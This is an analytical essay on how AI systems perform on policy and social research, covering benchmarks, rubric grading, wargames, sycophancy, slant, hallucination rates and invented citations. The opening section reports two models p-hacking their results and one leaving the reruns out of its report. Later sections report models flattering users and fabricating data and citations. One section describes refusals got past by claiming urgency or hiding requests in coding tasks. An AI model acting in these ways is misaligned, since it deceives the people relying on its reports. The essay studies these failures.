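In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used a test that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

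Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its final report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. This is a form of p-hacking, and the notes show that both models recognised it would inflate their scores.

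The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably described the human method. The models still failed to match it, so having the right idea wasn't enough.

Fable 5 did far better on a more familiar problem. Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. According to Build Fast with AI's *Fable 5 Closed 82% of the AI Research Gap* (2026), Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record. Both tasks had a numerical score, so ease of checking can't fully explain the difference. In the speed contest, agents could make progress by combining many small adjustments to a known procedure, whereas Owen and Bye asked for a new one.

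Newer models have not clearly overcome the problem. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges that required them to design their own experiments and choose how to measure success.

The weakness therefore extends beyond social questions, but it is harder to correct in social research. An agent studying AI can run a new experiment the same afternoon, and Owen and Bye were able to expose the inflated scores by examining the training runs and comparing the methods directly. An agent studying accident reporting has to work with the few regions that have adopted a rule. If it picks a misleading comparison, the next chance to catch the mistake comes when another region adopts such a rule, which may take years.

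## Policy analysis and advice judged by experts

A minister who must decide on the accident-reporting bill next month can't wait years to learn whether a comparison was misleading. Usually someone writes a memo, and an experienced official decides whether it is good enough to use. Tests of AI on this kind of work are set up the same way, with experts or model judges grading the result.

A good grade from experts can mean that a policy memo gets its facts right, such as what a bill says or how many accidents there were. It can also mean that the analysis leaves out no important option, cost or objection, or that a minister would do better by following the advice than by doing something else. Experts can check the facts against documents. Completeness is harder to judge, because nobody has a list of everything that matters. An expert's approval of the advice is only an opinion, since the rejected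 options go untested. Many tests combine two or three of these judgments into one score.

### Reading reports and writing briefs

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic skill for the research organisation RAND: telling how well a report supports a claim. A model drafted claims about RAND reports, but it struggled to write complex ones, so experts had to correct the drafts heavily. The tested systems sorted each claim into one of six categories and were right 48% to 54% of the time.

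*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, from the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives more detail. ChatGPT wrote it as a summary of the full report, so it needs the same caution as any machine's reading of a policy document. It describes how 16 experts checked 240 claims that OpenAI's o3 drafted about 14 reports. A hypothetical report can show how the categories differ. It finds that a reporting rule cut accidents by 8% in large hospitals but had no statistically significant effect in small ones, and that managers liked the rule while nurses were divided.

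| Category | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Stated in the report | Accidents fell by 8% in large hospitals. |
| Implied by the report | The evidence for the rule is stronger in large hospitals. |
| Partly true | Accidents fell significantly in large and small hospitals. |
| The report contains differing positions | Nurses support the rule. |
| Contradicted | The rule had no effect in large hospitals. |
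| Unsupported | The rule saved money. |

According to the newsletter, two systems searched the reports for relevant passages and scored 48% and 54%. A third, which read long stretches of text at once, scored 53%. Random guessing would score about 17%. When the researchers reduced the categories to true and false, accuracy rose to between 75% and 80%, so the systems often got the general direction right but the qualification wrong. In one case, a claim about teachers' stress said that several outcomes had risen significantly. One had not, but a system accepted the whole claim, an error that a minister would have to correct after repeating it in parliament.

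Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the researchers relied on individual experts' ratings and did not measure how often two experts would choose the same category. The systems are probably also out of date, since the model that drafted the claims came out in April 2025, and RAND recommends testing newer reasoning models. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar weakness in 15 models asked to predict professional fact-checkers' ratings of more than 6,000 political claims, also on a six-level scale. The models did poorly even with step-by-step reasoning and web search. Giving them good evidence helped, but RAND's systems made errors even though they already had the right reports.

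Officials also have to turn research into something a minister can read. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) compared policy briefs by 13 models with 85 briefs that scientists had written about their own papers. It reports that the models commonly left out central findings, invented numbers or causal claims, wrote too technically or at too much length, and made vague recommendations with little evidence. The last fault is easy to overlook because a vague recommendation is hard to call wrong.

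Training on only 639 examples improved the briefs, and a trained model with 27 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o, a much stronger general model at the time. But o3 had rewritten those examples to match the experts' style, and a model graded the results, so the training may have improved the models' style more than their judgement. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), models also wrote better recommendations when subject experts had designed the prompt.

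### How rubric grading works

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should contain and mistakes it should avoid, each with a weight. The grader decides which items apply to the answer, and a formula turns those decisions into a score. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, used this one to grade research reports:

score = total weight of the items that apply / total weight of the desirable items

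Mistakes have negative weights, and the score can't go below 0 or above 100%. A short rubric for a memo on the reporting bill might look like this:

| Item | Weight | Does it apply? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly which accidents the bill covers | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Compares the rules in aviation, medicine and nuclear power | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Estimates the cost to companies | +6 | No | 0 |
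| Sets out at least three options | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Cites the text of the bill | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Makes an unsupported claim about the bill's effects | −10 | Yes | −10 |

The memo gets 19 out of 35 points, or 54%. If its author adds the cost and deletes the unsupported claim, the score rises to 100%.

A memo with a perfect rubric score could still recommend the wrong thing. Suppose it advises a minister to publish the name of every company that reports an accident, and companies respond by reporting nothing. The rubric has no item for this because its writer didn't think of it. The writer could add an item for recommending confidentiality, but the rubric would then reward agreement with the writer, who might be wrong. Adding up points also lets many small strengths offset a fatal error.

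Real rubrics are much longer. The rubrics in DRACO average 39 items, about half of which concern facts. Its 100 tasks are based on requests that users made to the research agent of Perplexity, an AI search company. An expert drafted each rubric with a model's help, and a second expert reviewed it. If Perplexity's agent scored above 90%, the rubric went back for revision.

A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, did the grading. These are the scores of four systems, in per cent:

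| | Perplexity (running Claude Opus 4.6) | Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI Deep Research (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 67.9 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| Breadth and depth | 66.0 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 51.4 |
| Presentation | 90.3 | 73.8 | 87.1 | 63.2 |
| Citations | 64.6 | 56.2 | 51.5 | 45.8 |

All four did best on presentation. This may partly be because the presentation items are easier to satisfy, but it is a concern for a ministry because, as Harvard D3 points out, non-specialists find errors hardest to detect in well-polished work. Perplexity wrote the test, and its own product scored highest, though the rule about revising rubrics made the test harder for that product.

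DRACO also provides little evidence about contested advice. Its ten subject areas include law, finance and medicine but not public policy. A filter kept only tasks on which several experts would agree about what makes a good answer, which would probably exclude the question of whether to pass the reporting bill.

### What the score depends on

Changing the judge can change a system's score far more than using a better model in the system does. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. All three judges ranked the top four systems in the same order, so the scores are better for choosing between systems than for deciding whether a report is good enough to use.

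This makes it hard to measure progress since DRACO appeared in February 2026. A leaderboard on Steel.dev lists Anthropic's own result of 77.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model. Claude Fable 5, which is newer still, scored only 65.3%, but in an outside test with a stricter judge and 93 of the 100 tasks. It was the best single model in that test. The leaderboard includes a warning against comparing results from different judges.

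Model judges may also favour their own work. In the study of policy recommendations, models from OpenAI and Cohere each gave higher scores to their own outputs. Still, a model can apply a rubric much as people do. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates in public policy who used the same rubric. That is good evidence that the judge can replace those graders, but it doesn't show that the rubric rewards good advice, because the judge and the graders both used it.

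### Consulting work with planted traps

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants graded three agents on 70 tasks, each with two to four files of source material. To make it harder for a polished answer to hide mistakes, the files contained traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text, or figures that need a weighted average where a careless reader would take a simple one. A policy equivalent would be a table that counts one region's accidents by month and another's by year.

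Each answer was graded on about 15 yes-or-no checks, such as whether a final number was correct. A consultant also scored it from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accurate data, sound reasoning, relevance, correct execution and usable format. To be acceptable, an answer needed an average score of at least 2.5, no zeros, and a pass on at least 80% of the checks. A fatal error could therefore make an otherwise attractive report unacceptable. In one task, a single wrong revenue figure would lead a packaging company to mistakenly commit about €4.5 billion.

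OpenAI's o3-based agent produced 11 acceptable answers out of 70, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced nine each. On 45 tasks all three failed. The agents made different mistakes:

| Number of tasks (out of 70) with this problem | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up data | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| A calculation error that spread to later results | 37 | 38 | 21 |
| Missed a trap | 10 | 24 | 13 |
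| Did not read the supplied files | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| Left out a required section | 16 | 25 | 16 |
| Made-up citations | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Technical failure | 7 | 4 | 11 |

These counts are approximate, because a Claude model extracted them from the graders' comments and a simpler program doing the same job often disagreed with it. In one task, about delivery riders in India, Claude cited a Chinese data sheet for an electronic component and two web pages about programming. The pages exist, so a check for dead links would not have caught the problem.

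Claude's result probably reflects the set-up as well as the model. Unread files may explain much of the data it made up, and the number of tasks on which o3 read no files fell from 20 in an earlier version of the test to three in this one. Opus 4.6 also handled files well when it reran published social science in Claude Code. Even in this test, it did best of the three on tasks that required working out which intermediate quantities to calculate. A better scaffold might therefore prevent much of the made-up data, but it would not necessarily help an agent notice a misleading footnote.

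The low acceptance rates are hard to interpret because no human consultants attempted the tasks. The agents are far behind if a junior consultant's typical first draft would pass 60% of the time, but nearly level and much cheaper if it would pass 20% of the time. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that Asthana and colleagues describe, experts compare an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The same method would suit policy memos if the people writing the human versions had the same files as the agents and a realistic deadline.

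### Advice in a crisis

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, which the Washington think tank CSIS built with the company Scale AI, tests which decisions models recommend in 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario has two or three options, and the researchers varied the countries involved to collect 66,473 answers. When the choice was between escalating and not escalating, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Both models, which date from 2024, were more likely to recommend escalation when advising France or the United Kingdom than when advising the other countries shown.

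The same partners tested eight current models on nuclear policy in Scale AI's *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in December 2026. Some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option in about 8% of their answers to crisis scenarios, and others in about 23%. A model's behaviour in crises also didn't predict its answers about arms control.

The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. On average, they gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of prompts. The models may still be fairly consistent, since a model that gives its most common answer 84% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.84⁵). But an official who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is the model's most common one.

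The country being advised affected the rate of nuclear choices more than added pressure for a nuclear strike did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while extra sentences that increased the pressure changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Scale AI says the test can't show whether the difference between countries is bias or a reasonable response to different situations. The questions also have no correct answers to grade against, so the test measures how models differ but not which gives the best advice.

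Longer simulations let a crisis develop. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) reported that all five models in an early set of wargames escalated to some degree and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

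King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) quotes Payne's summary that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and in two other games a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

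GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from a simulated border dispute. Their AI players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's models chose from a list. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say which difference mattered. But if the goal mattered, an official could get much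 more aggressive advice by asking how to win a dispute instead of how to handle it.

Payne's games had no human players, so they don't show whether people would have been more restrained. Nearly every game ended in a knockout victory, which may have favoured whoever escalated, and people also take risks in games that they wouldn't take in life. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did compare models with people. In a simulated US-China crisis, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented. This comparison is more informative than a count of nuclear strikes, though the models are now old. It also measures only how far the models differed from the experts, who could not test their own choices in a real crisis either.

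One of Payne's games shows how good analysis can lead to a bad decision. On the second-to-last turn, Claude was close to winning. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not acted on its earlier nuclear threats and that desperation might lead it to do so, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won. Claude would probably have received credit under a rubric for identifying the danger.

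Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without a documented safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin would instead use such games to look for weaknesses in AI advisers. One worry is that the same model may choose what a player attempts and decide what happens. A ministry could have a similar problem if it rehearsed the reporting law with models playing the companies and another model deciding how many accidents they report. If all the models wrongly assumed that companies obey the law, the rehearsal would go smoothly and miss the noncompliance.

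## Tests and reports of failure: flattery, slant, guessing and invented sources

An expert who grades a policy memo normally sees only the memo written for one version of the request. The memo might have been different if the minister had mentioned supporting the accident-reporting bill, or had called it "red tape". To check for this, researchers have to make the same request in several ways and compare the answers.

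### Flattery

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means that a model's conclusions move towards the user's view. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) traces it to training with a reward model. The reward model learns from the preferences of human raters, who tend to like answers that agree with them, so the assistant learns to agree.

Timoneda measured this in 7,500 conversations with six systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The users were otherwise identical, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the identity.

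All six systems agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took whichever position the user held, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, though it did not adopt the conservatives' views. Grok, from xAI, agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the systems kept the same position whoever was asking.

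The pizza result suggests that AI systems agree with users by default and that developers have trained them not to on subjects they expected to cause trouble. A duty to report AI accidents is probably not one of those subjects. It also lacks the kind of settled answer that kept most systems steady on climate change.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ministry work by using 450 dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each dilemma, 13 models commented on a news event that contained evidence for both sides. Some versions included an opinion stated by the user, some a description of the user's political group, and some both. Three model judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers subtracted the score for the version with no information about the user.

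The models that moved most in response to opinions were not necessarily the ones that moved most in response to identities. When a user gave both, the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For example, if an opinion alone moved a comment by 2 points and a description of the user alone moved it by 1, both together might move it by 2.5. Because a description can have an effect on its own, an official who keeps quiet about the bill may still get a flattering answer, since the assistant has a profile of the official from earlier conversations.

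Flattery often softens a judgement without reversing it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared what seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, concluded independently with what they told the user. When people asked about their own unpopular opinions, models that had independently disagreed often told them they were partly right, but hardly ever agreed outright. In a policy memo, this softening could turn "this bill will fail" into "this bill carries some risks". Longer conversations increase flattery. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which several rounds of argument produced two to three times as much flattery as a direct question.

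There is little evidence that newer models flatter less. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, which is hardly an improvement. In the immigration reanalysis, telling Claude Code to look for support changed its conclusions far more than its estimates, and a minister is more likely to read the conclusions.

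People are also bad at noticing flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants trusted flattering models more and rated them as less biased. A ministry can check for flattery by asking again in a new conversation, with the opposite opinion and a different user profile. If the recommendation changes, it depended on the user and not on the evidence.

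### Political slant

A model can have a political slant even when it knows nothing about the user. The usual test is a political questionnaire, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. Timoneda cites one study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. In another study he cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. The referendums are better evidence for policy work because they concern particular measures, as a minister's questions would.

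Developers use other methods. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks its models to argue for opposite positions and compares the results. These tests vary the question but not the person asking it, so they can miss flattery entirely. If a system's answers score −4 when liberals ask and +4 when conservatives ask, its average is 0, the same as for a system that gives everyone a neutral answer. A score based only on the positions a system takes would also miss Claude's pattern on abortion, where the difference was in who got an answer.

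Not all models lean the same way. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned to the left, and Grok's mostly leaned to the right. A ministry could use this difference by giving the same request to Grok and one of the others. Where their memos differ, the disagreement may well be about values, which the minister ought to settle anyway.

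Slant can come from the training text, the raters, the company's written rules or a filter added afterwards, and outsiders usually can't tell which. It can also come from what a model can read. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, Hall says a fellow in his Stanford lab tested what various models advised Japanese voters to do in a recent national election. The models very often recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters. Hall thinks this is probably because the party runs an online newspaper that AI systems can read, while the major Japanese media block them.

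If that is right, retraining the model to be neutral would not fix the problem, which could easily arise in policy research too. An agent studying accident reporting may find an industry association's position papers free online and the best academic studies behind a paywall, and then write a memo that relies mostly on the position papers.

### Sensitivity to wording

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates three ways a request can carry political information. It can use a contested term, such as "red tape" for a reporting duty. It can contain a loaded premise, as in "given that regulation is driving AI companies abroad, should the minister back the bill?" It can also describe the user's background, which raises the flattery problem again. The first two are harder for an official to avoid, because people seldom notice the assumptions in their own questions.

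Whether a chatbot answers can also depend on the language of the question. In a 2025 study that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that during the 2026 American midterm campaign, seven chatbots gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

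Gardner's organisation, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, also found that hostile questions changed which sources the chatbots cited. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while the shares going to local news, partisan outlets and social media rose. Asking an agent why a regulator has failed may therefore produce different documents from asking how it has performed.

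Even refusals can depend on phrasing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates in New York. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the voter was in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot but Gemini had given candidate lists to both a liberal and a conservative user. Hall's lab got similar results with requests inspired by dictators' methods. Claude and ChatGPT refused every direct request, but when the lab hid the same purpose inside a coding task, all five models it tested complied almost every time.

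In another experiment, more directly about automated researchers, Hall gave hundreds of agents either creative or repetitive work, with different pay and management styles, and then surveyed their political attitudes. Agents that had done repetitive work were more likely to doubt the legitimacy of the system, and they passed this attitude on in instructions they wrote for later agents. An agent that spends a week cleaning hospital records could in principle write a slightly different memo because of that work, but Hall doesn't report whether the shift affects research conclusions.

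### Guessing

A model guesses when it gives a definite answer to a question it can't answer correctly. Ordinary tests encourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" scores higher.

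The company Artificial Analysis uses this kind of penalty in its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, a test of factual recall in six fields. It also publishes a "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

The rate covers only the questions the model did not get right, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The table converts three of these rates into results for 100 questions. The Opus figures are calculated from its overall score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

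| | Correct | Wrong | Neither (mainly no answer) | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have got at least about 65 out of every 100 right. That leaves at most about 35, and 59% of 35 is about 20, so it gave at most about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. This is still a lot, but far fewer than if it had been wrong 59% of the time.

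Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus gives about 7 more correct answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true for a researcher who is collecting leads and will check them all. Argon gives 10 fewer correct answers than Carbon and 2 to 3 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a correct one does good, as it might in a statement to parliament.

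Newer models don't reliably guess less. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and its successor's was nine points higher. Carbon guesses more than Argon, though it also recalls more facts. The lowest available rate has fallen from 17% in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, when GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's leading model. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, so the earlier and current rates aren't strictly comparable. The benchmark also measures what a model can recall, and an agent with a search engine could look up many of the answers.

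### Invented sources in published reports

A made-up citation is a guess in the form of a reference. The model was trained on millions of references, so it can easily produce a suitable author, a plausible title and a real journal for a paper that does not exist.

The best-known case is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025, for about A$440,000. It examined the computer system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o, and repaid part of the fee. The government said that the recommendations had not changed, but that may mean they never depended much on the sources.

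Like Deloitte's report, a White House commission's report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. The news site NOTUS found seven of them in May 2025. The White House blamed formatting problems and did not confirm that anybody had used AI.

Invented references are among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can search for the title. But in the consulting tasks with planted traps, all three agents made up data more often than they made up citations. A false accident figure attributed to a real source could stay in a report for years.

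People make citation errors too, usually by citing a real paper that does not say what they claim. In a 2015 review of medical journals, Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge found that about a quarter of the references they examined did not fully support the statement they were attached to, and about 12% had serious errors of this kind. Human reports should therefore be checked more carefully, and a fair test of AI reports would have to include reading the cited papers, not just confirming that they exist.

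### Voting rules

Questions about how to vote are a useful test because they have definite answers and mistakes matter. Gardner's organisation collected 151,872 answers from seven chatbots about 63 close races in the 2026 midterms, using questions taken from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

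Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had collected part of their data through its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results.

An earlier study, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, had much more favourable results. It tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026. In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. In the second, neither made any errors, though many of the correct answers were incomplete. By comparison, nearly 36% of the answers about elections in Forum AI's study contained at least one factual error.

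These rates of 0%, 14% and 36% come from different questions, chatbots and definitions of an error, so they can't show a trend. ChatGPT's error rate was zero in early 2026 and one in ten in October, but harder questions or a stricter standard may explain the difference as much as any change in the system. The most useful finding for policy work is the large difference between products in the October test. Claude leads in much of the coding and reanalysis evidence but did worst on voting rules, so a model's research record is a poor guide to whether it will get a filing date right.

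### Counting failures without counting uses

Scandals can't show how often AI-assisted government reports go wrong, because no government publishes how many it produces. Suppose journalists find 20 government reports with invented sources. Those are 20% of the total if governments published 100 reports with AI help, but 0.02% if they published 100,000. The true failure rate could be higher in either case, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed.

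The same problem affects what seems to be the largest count. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The increase could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that more judges look for invented cases. The article's figures also need some caution because its title gives Argon's guessing rate as Carbon's.

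Evaluations that check every result avoid this problem, and some have gone well. In 2025 the British government's AI team tried a tool called Consult on a public consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland. The tool grouped more than 2,000 responses by theme and found nearly the same themes as officials did. This is a good task for a language model because officials can compare a sample with their own sorting, and one misplaced response makes little difference to the overall results.

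Hall gave Claude his own 2020 study of voting by post and asked it to reproduce the results and add newer elections. It reproduced all twelve coefficients in the main tables and drafted the extended paper in under an hour, while the original took several months. A doctoral student then collected the data again by hand and found some mistakes, but the correlation between the two datasets was above 0.99. Hall is an enthusiast, and OpenAI funded the series that includes his essay, but the student's audit is the kind of check that the Deloitte report lacked.

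Chatbots also did fairly well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time. One of the experts NPR consulted said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class did as well with an ordinary search engine. That is only an impression, but comparing chatbots with students is fairer than expecting perfection.

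Standard benchmarks don't yet fully test AI agents on government work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents. They looked for tests with realistic government tasks that depend on one another, like the steps of casework, and with results for cost and fairness as well as accuracy. None of the tests met all the criteria.

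A government could get a usable failure rate more directly from a random sample of its recent reports, some written with AI and some without. It could pay people who don't know which is which to check every citation and figure. A few hundred reports would be enough to show whether a problem as common as the one in the medical journals had improved or worsened. Checkers could also record how serious each error was and whether it affected a recommendation, which a count of scandals rarely shows.

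## What this implies for delegating AI governance research

AI governance research includes all five jobs that make up policy and social research. Measuring how fast models improve is mostly data analysis. Researchers also estimate how the public and AI companies would respond to a rule, and forecast what parliaments and rival governments will do. Comparing company safety policies or designing a new rule is original policy research, and telling a government which rule to adopt is advice. An automated researcher may be ready for some of these jobs and not others, so it helps to divide a proposal to delegate research into its parts.

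Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a suitable proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself, and this period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

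Suppose a minister must decide whether to support the 60-day wait, and an official has an automated researcher to help prepare the advice.

### Dividing up the waiting period

The official would first want to know how much the wait would slow AI research. A company can carry on with its previous model in the meantime, so it loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided:

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)

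A 60-day wait delays research by 12 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, and by 30 days if it doubles the speed. Over six new models, the delays would total 72 and 180 days respectively, provided each wait ends before the next begins.

Published estimates come from a more detailed simulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when AI would far surpass people, and found that a 14-day wait delayed that point by 37 days. Lifland (2026), writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

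An automated researcher should be good at building the simulation, because that is mainly coding. The official can check the program with cases that have known answers. For example, a wait of zero days should cause no delay, and neither should a new model that is no better than the old one. The inputs are much harder to check. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR, which put Anthropic's speed-up at about twofold, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The two published estimates also agree partly because they use the same simulation.

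Anthropic could measure the most important input directly. When its 14 days are over, it could give the new model to a random half of its research teams two weeks before the others and compare how much the two groups get done.

Rivals' reactions are harder to study. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also says good practices spread between companies. He writes that when job candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of some practice, the rival almost always becomes more interested in it. An automated researcher could compare this claim with when companies adopted such practices, and the official could check the dates against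 the original announcements.

Forecasts can answer some of the remaining questions. The best AI forecasters roughly match professionals on questions like whether another leading company will announce a wait of at least 14 days by the end of March. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions, such as how Chinese companies would respond to an American law. Models playing national leaders also behaved very differently in different crisis simulations, perhaps partly because of the goals they were given. The official could ask about the Chinese companies in several ways and discard any answer that depends on the wording, but could not check the remaining answers unless the law passed.

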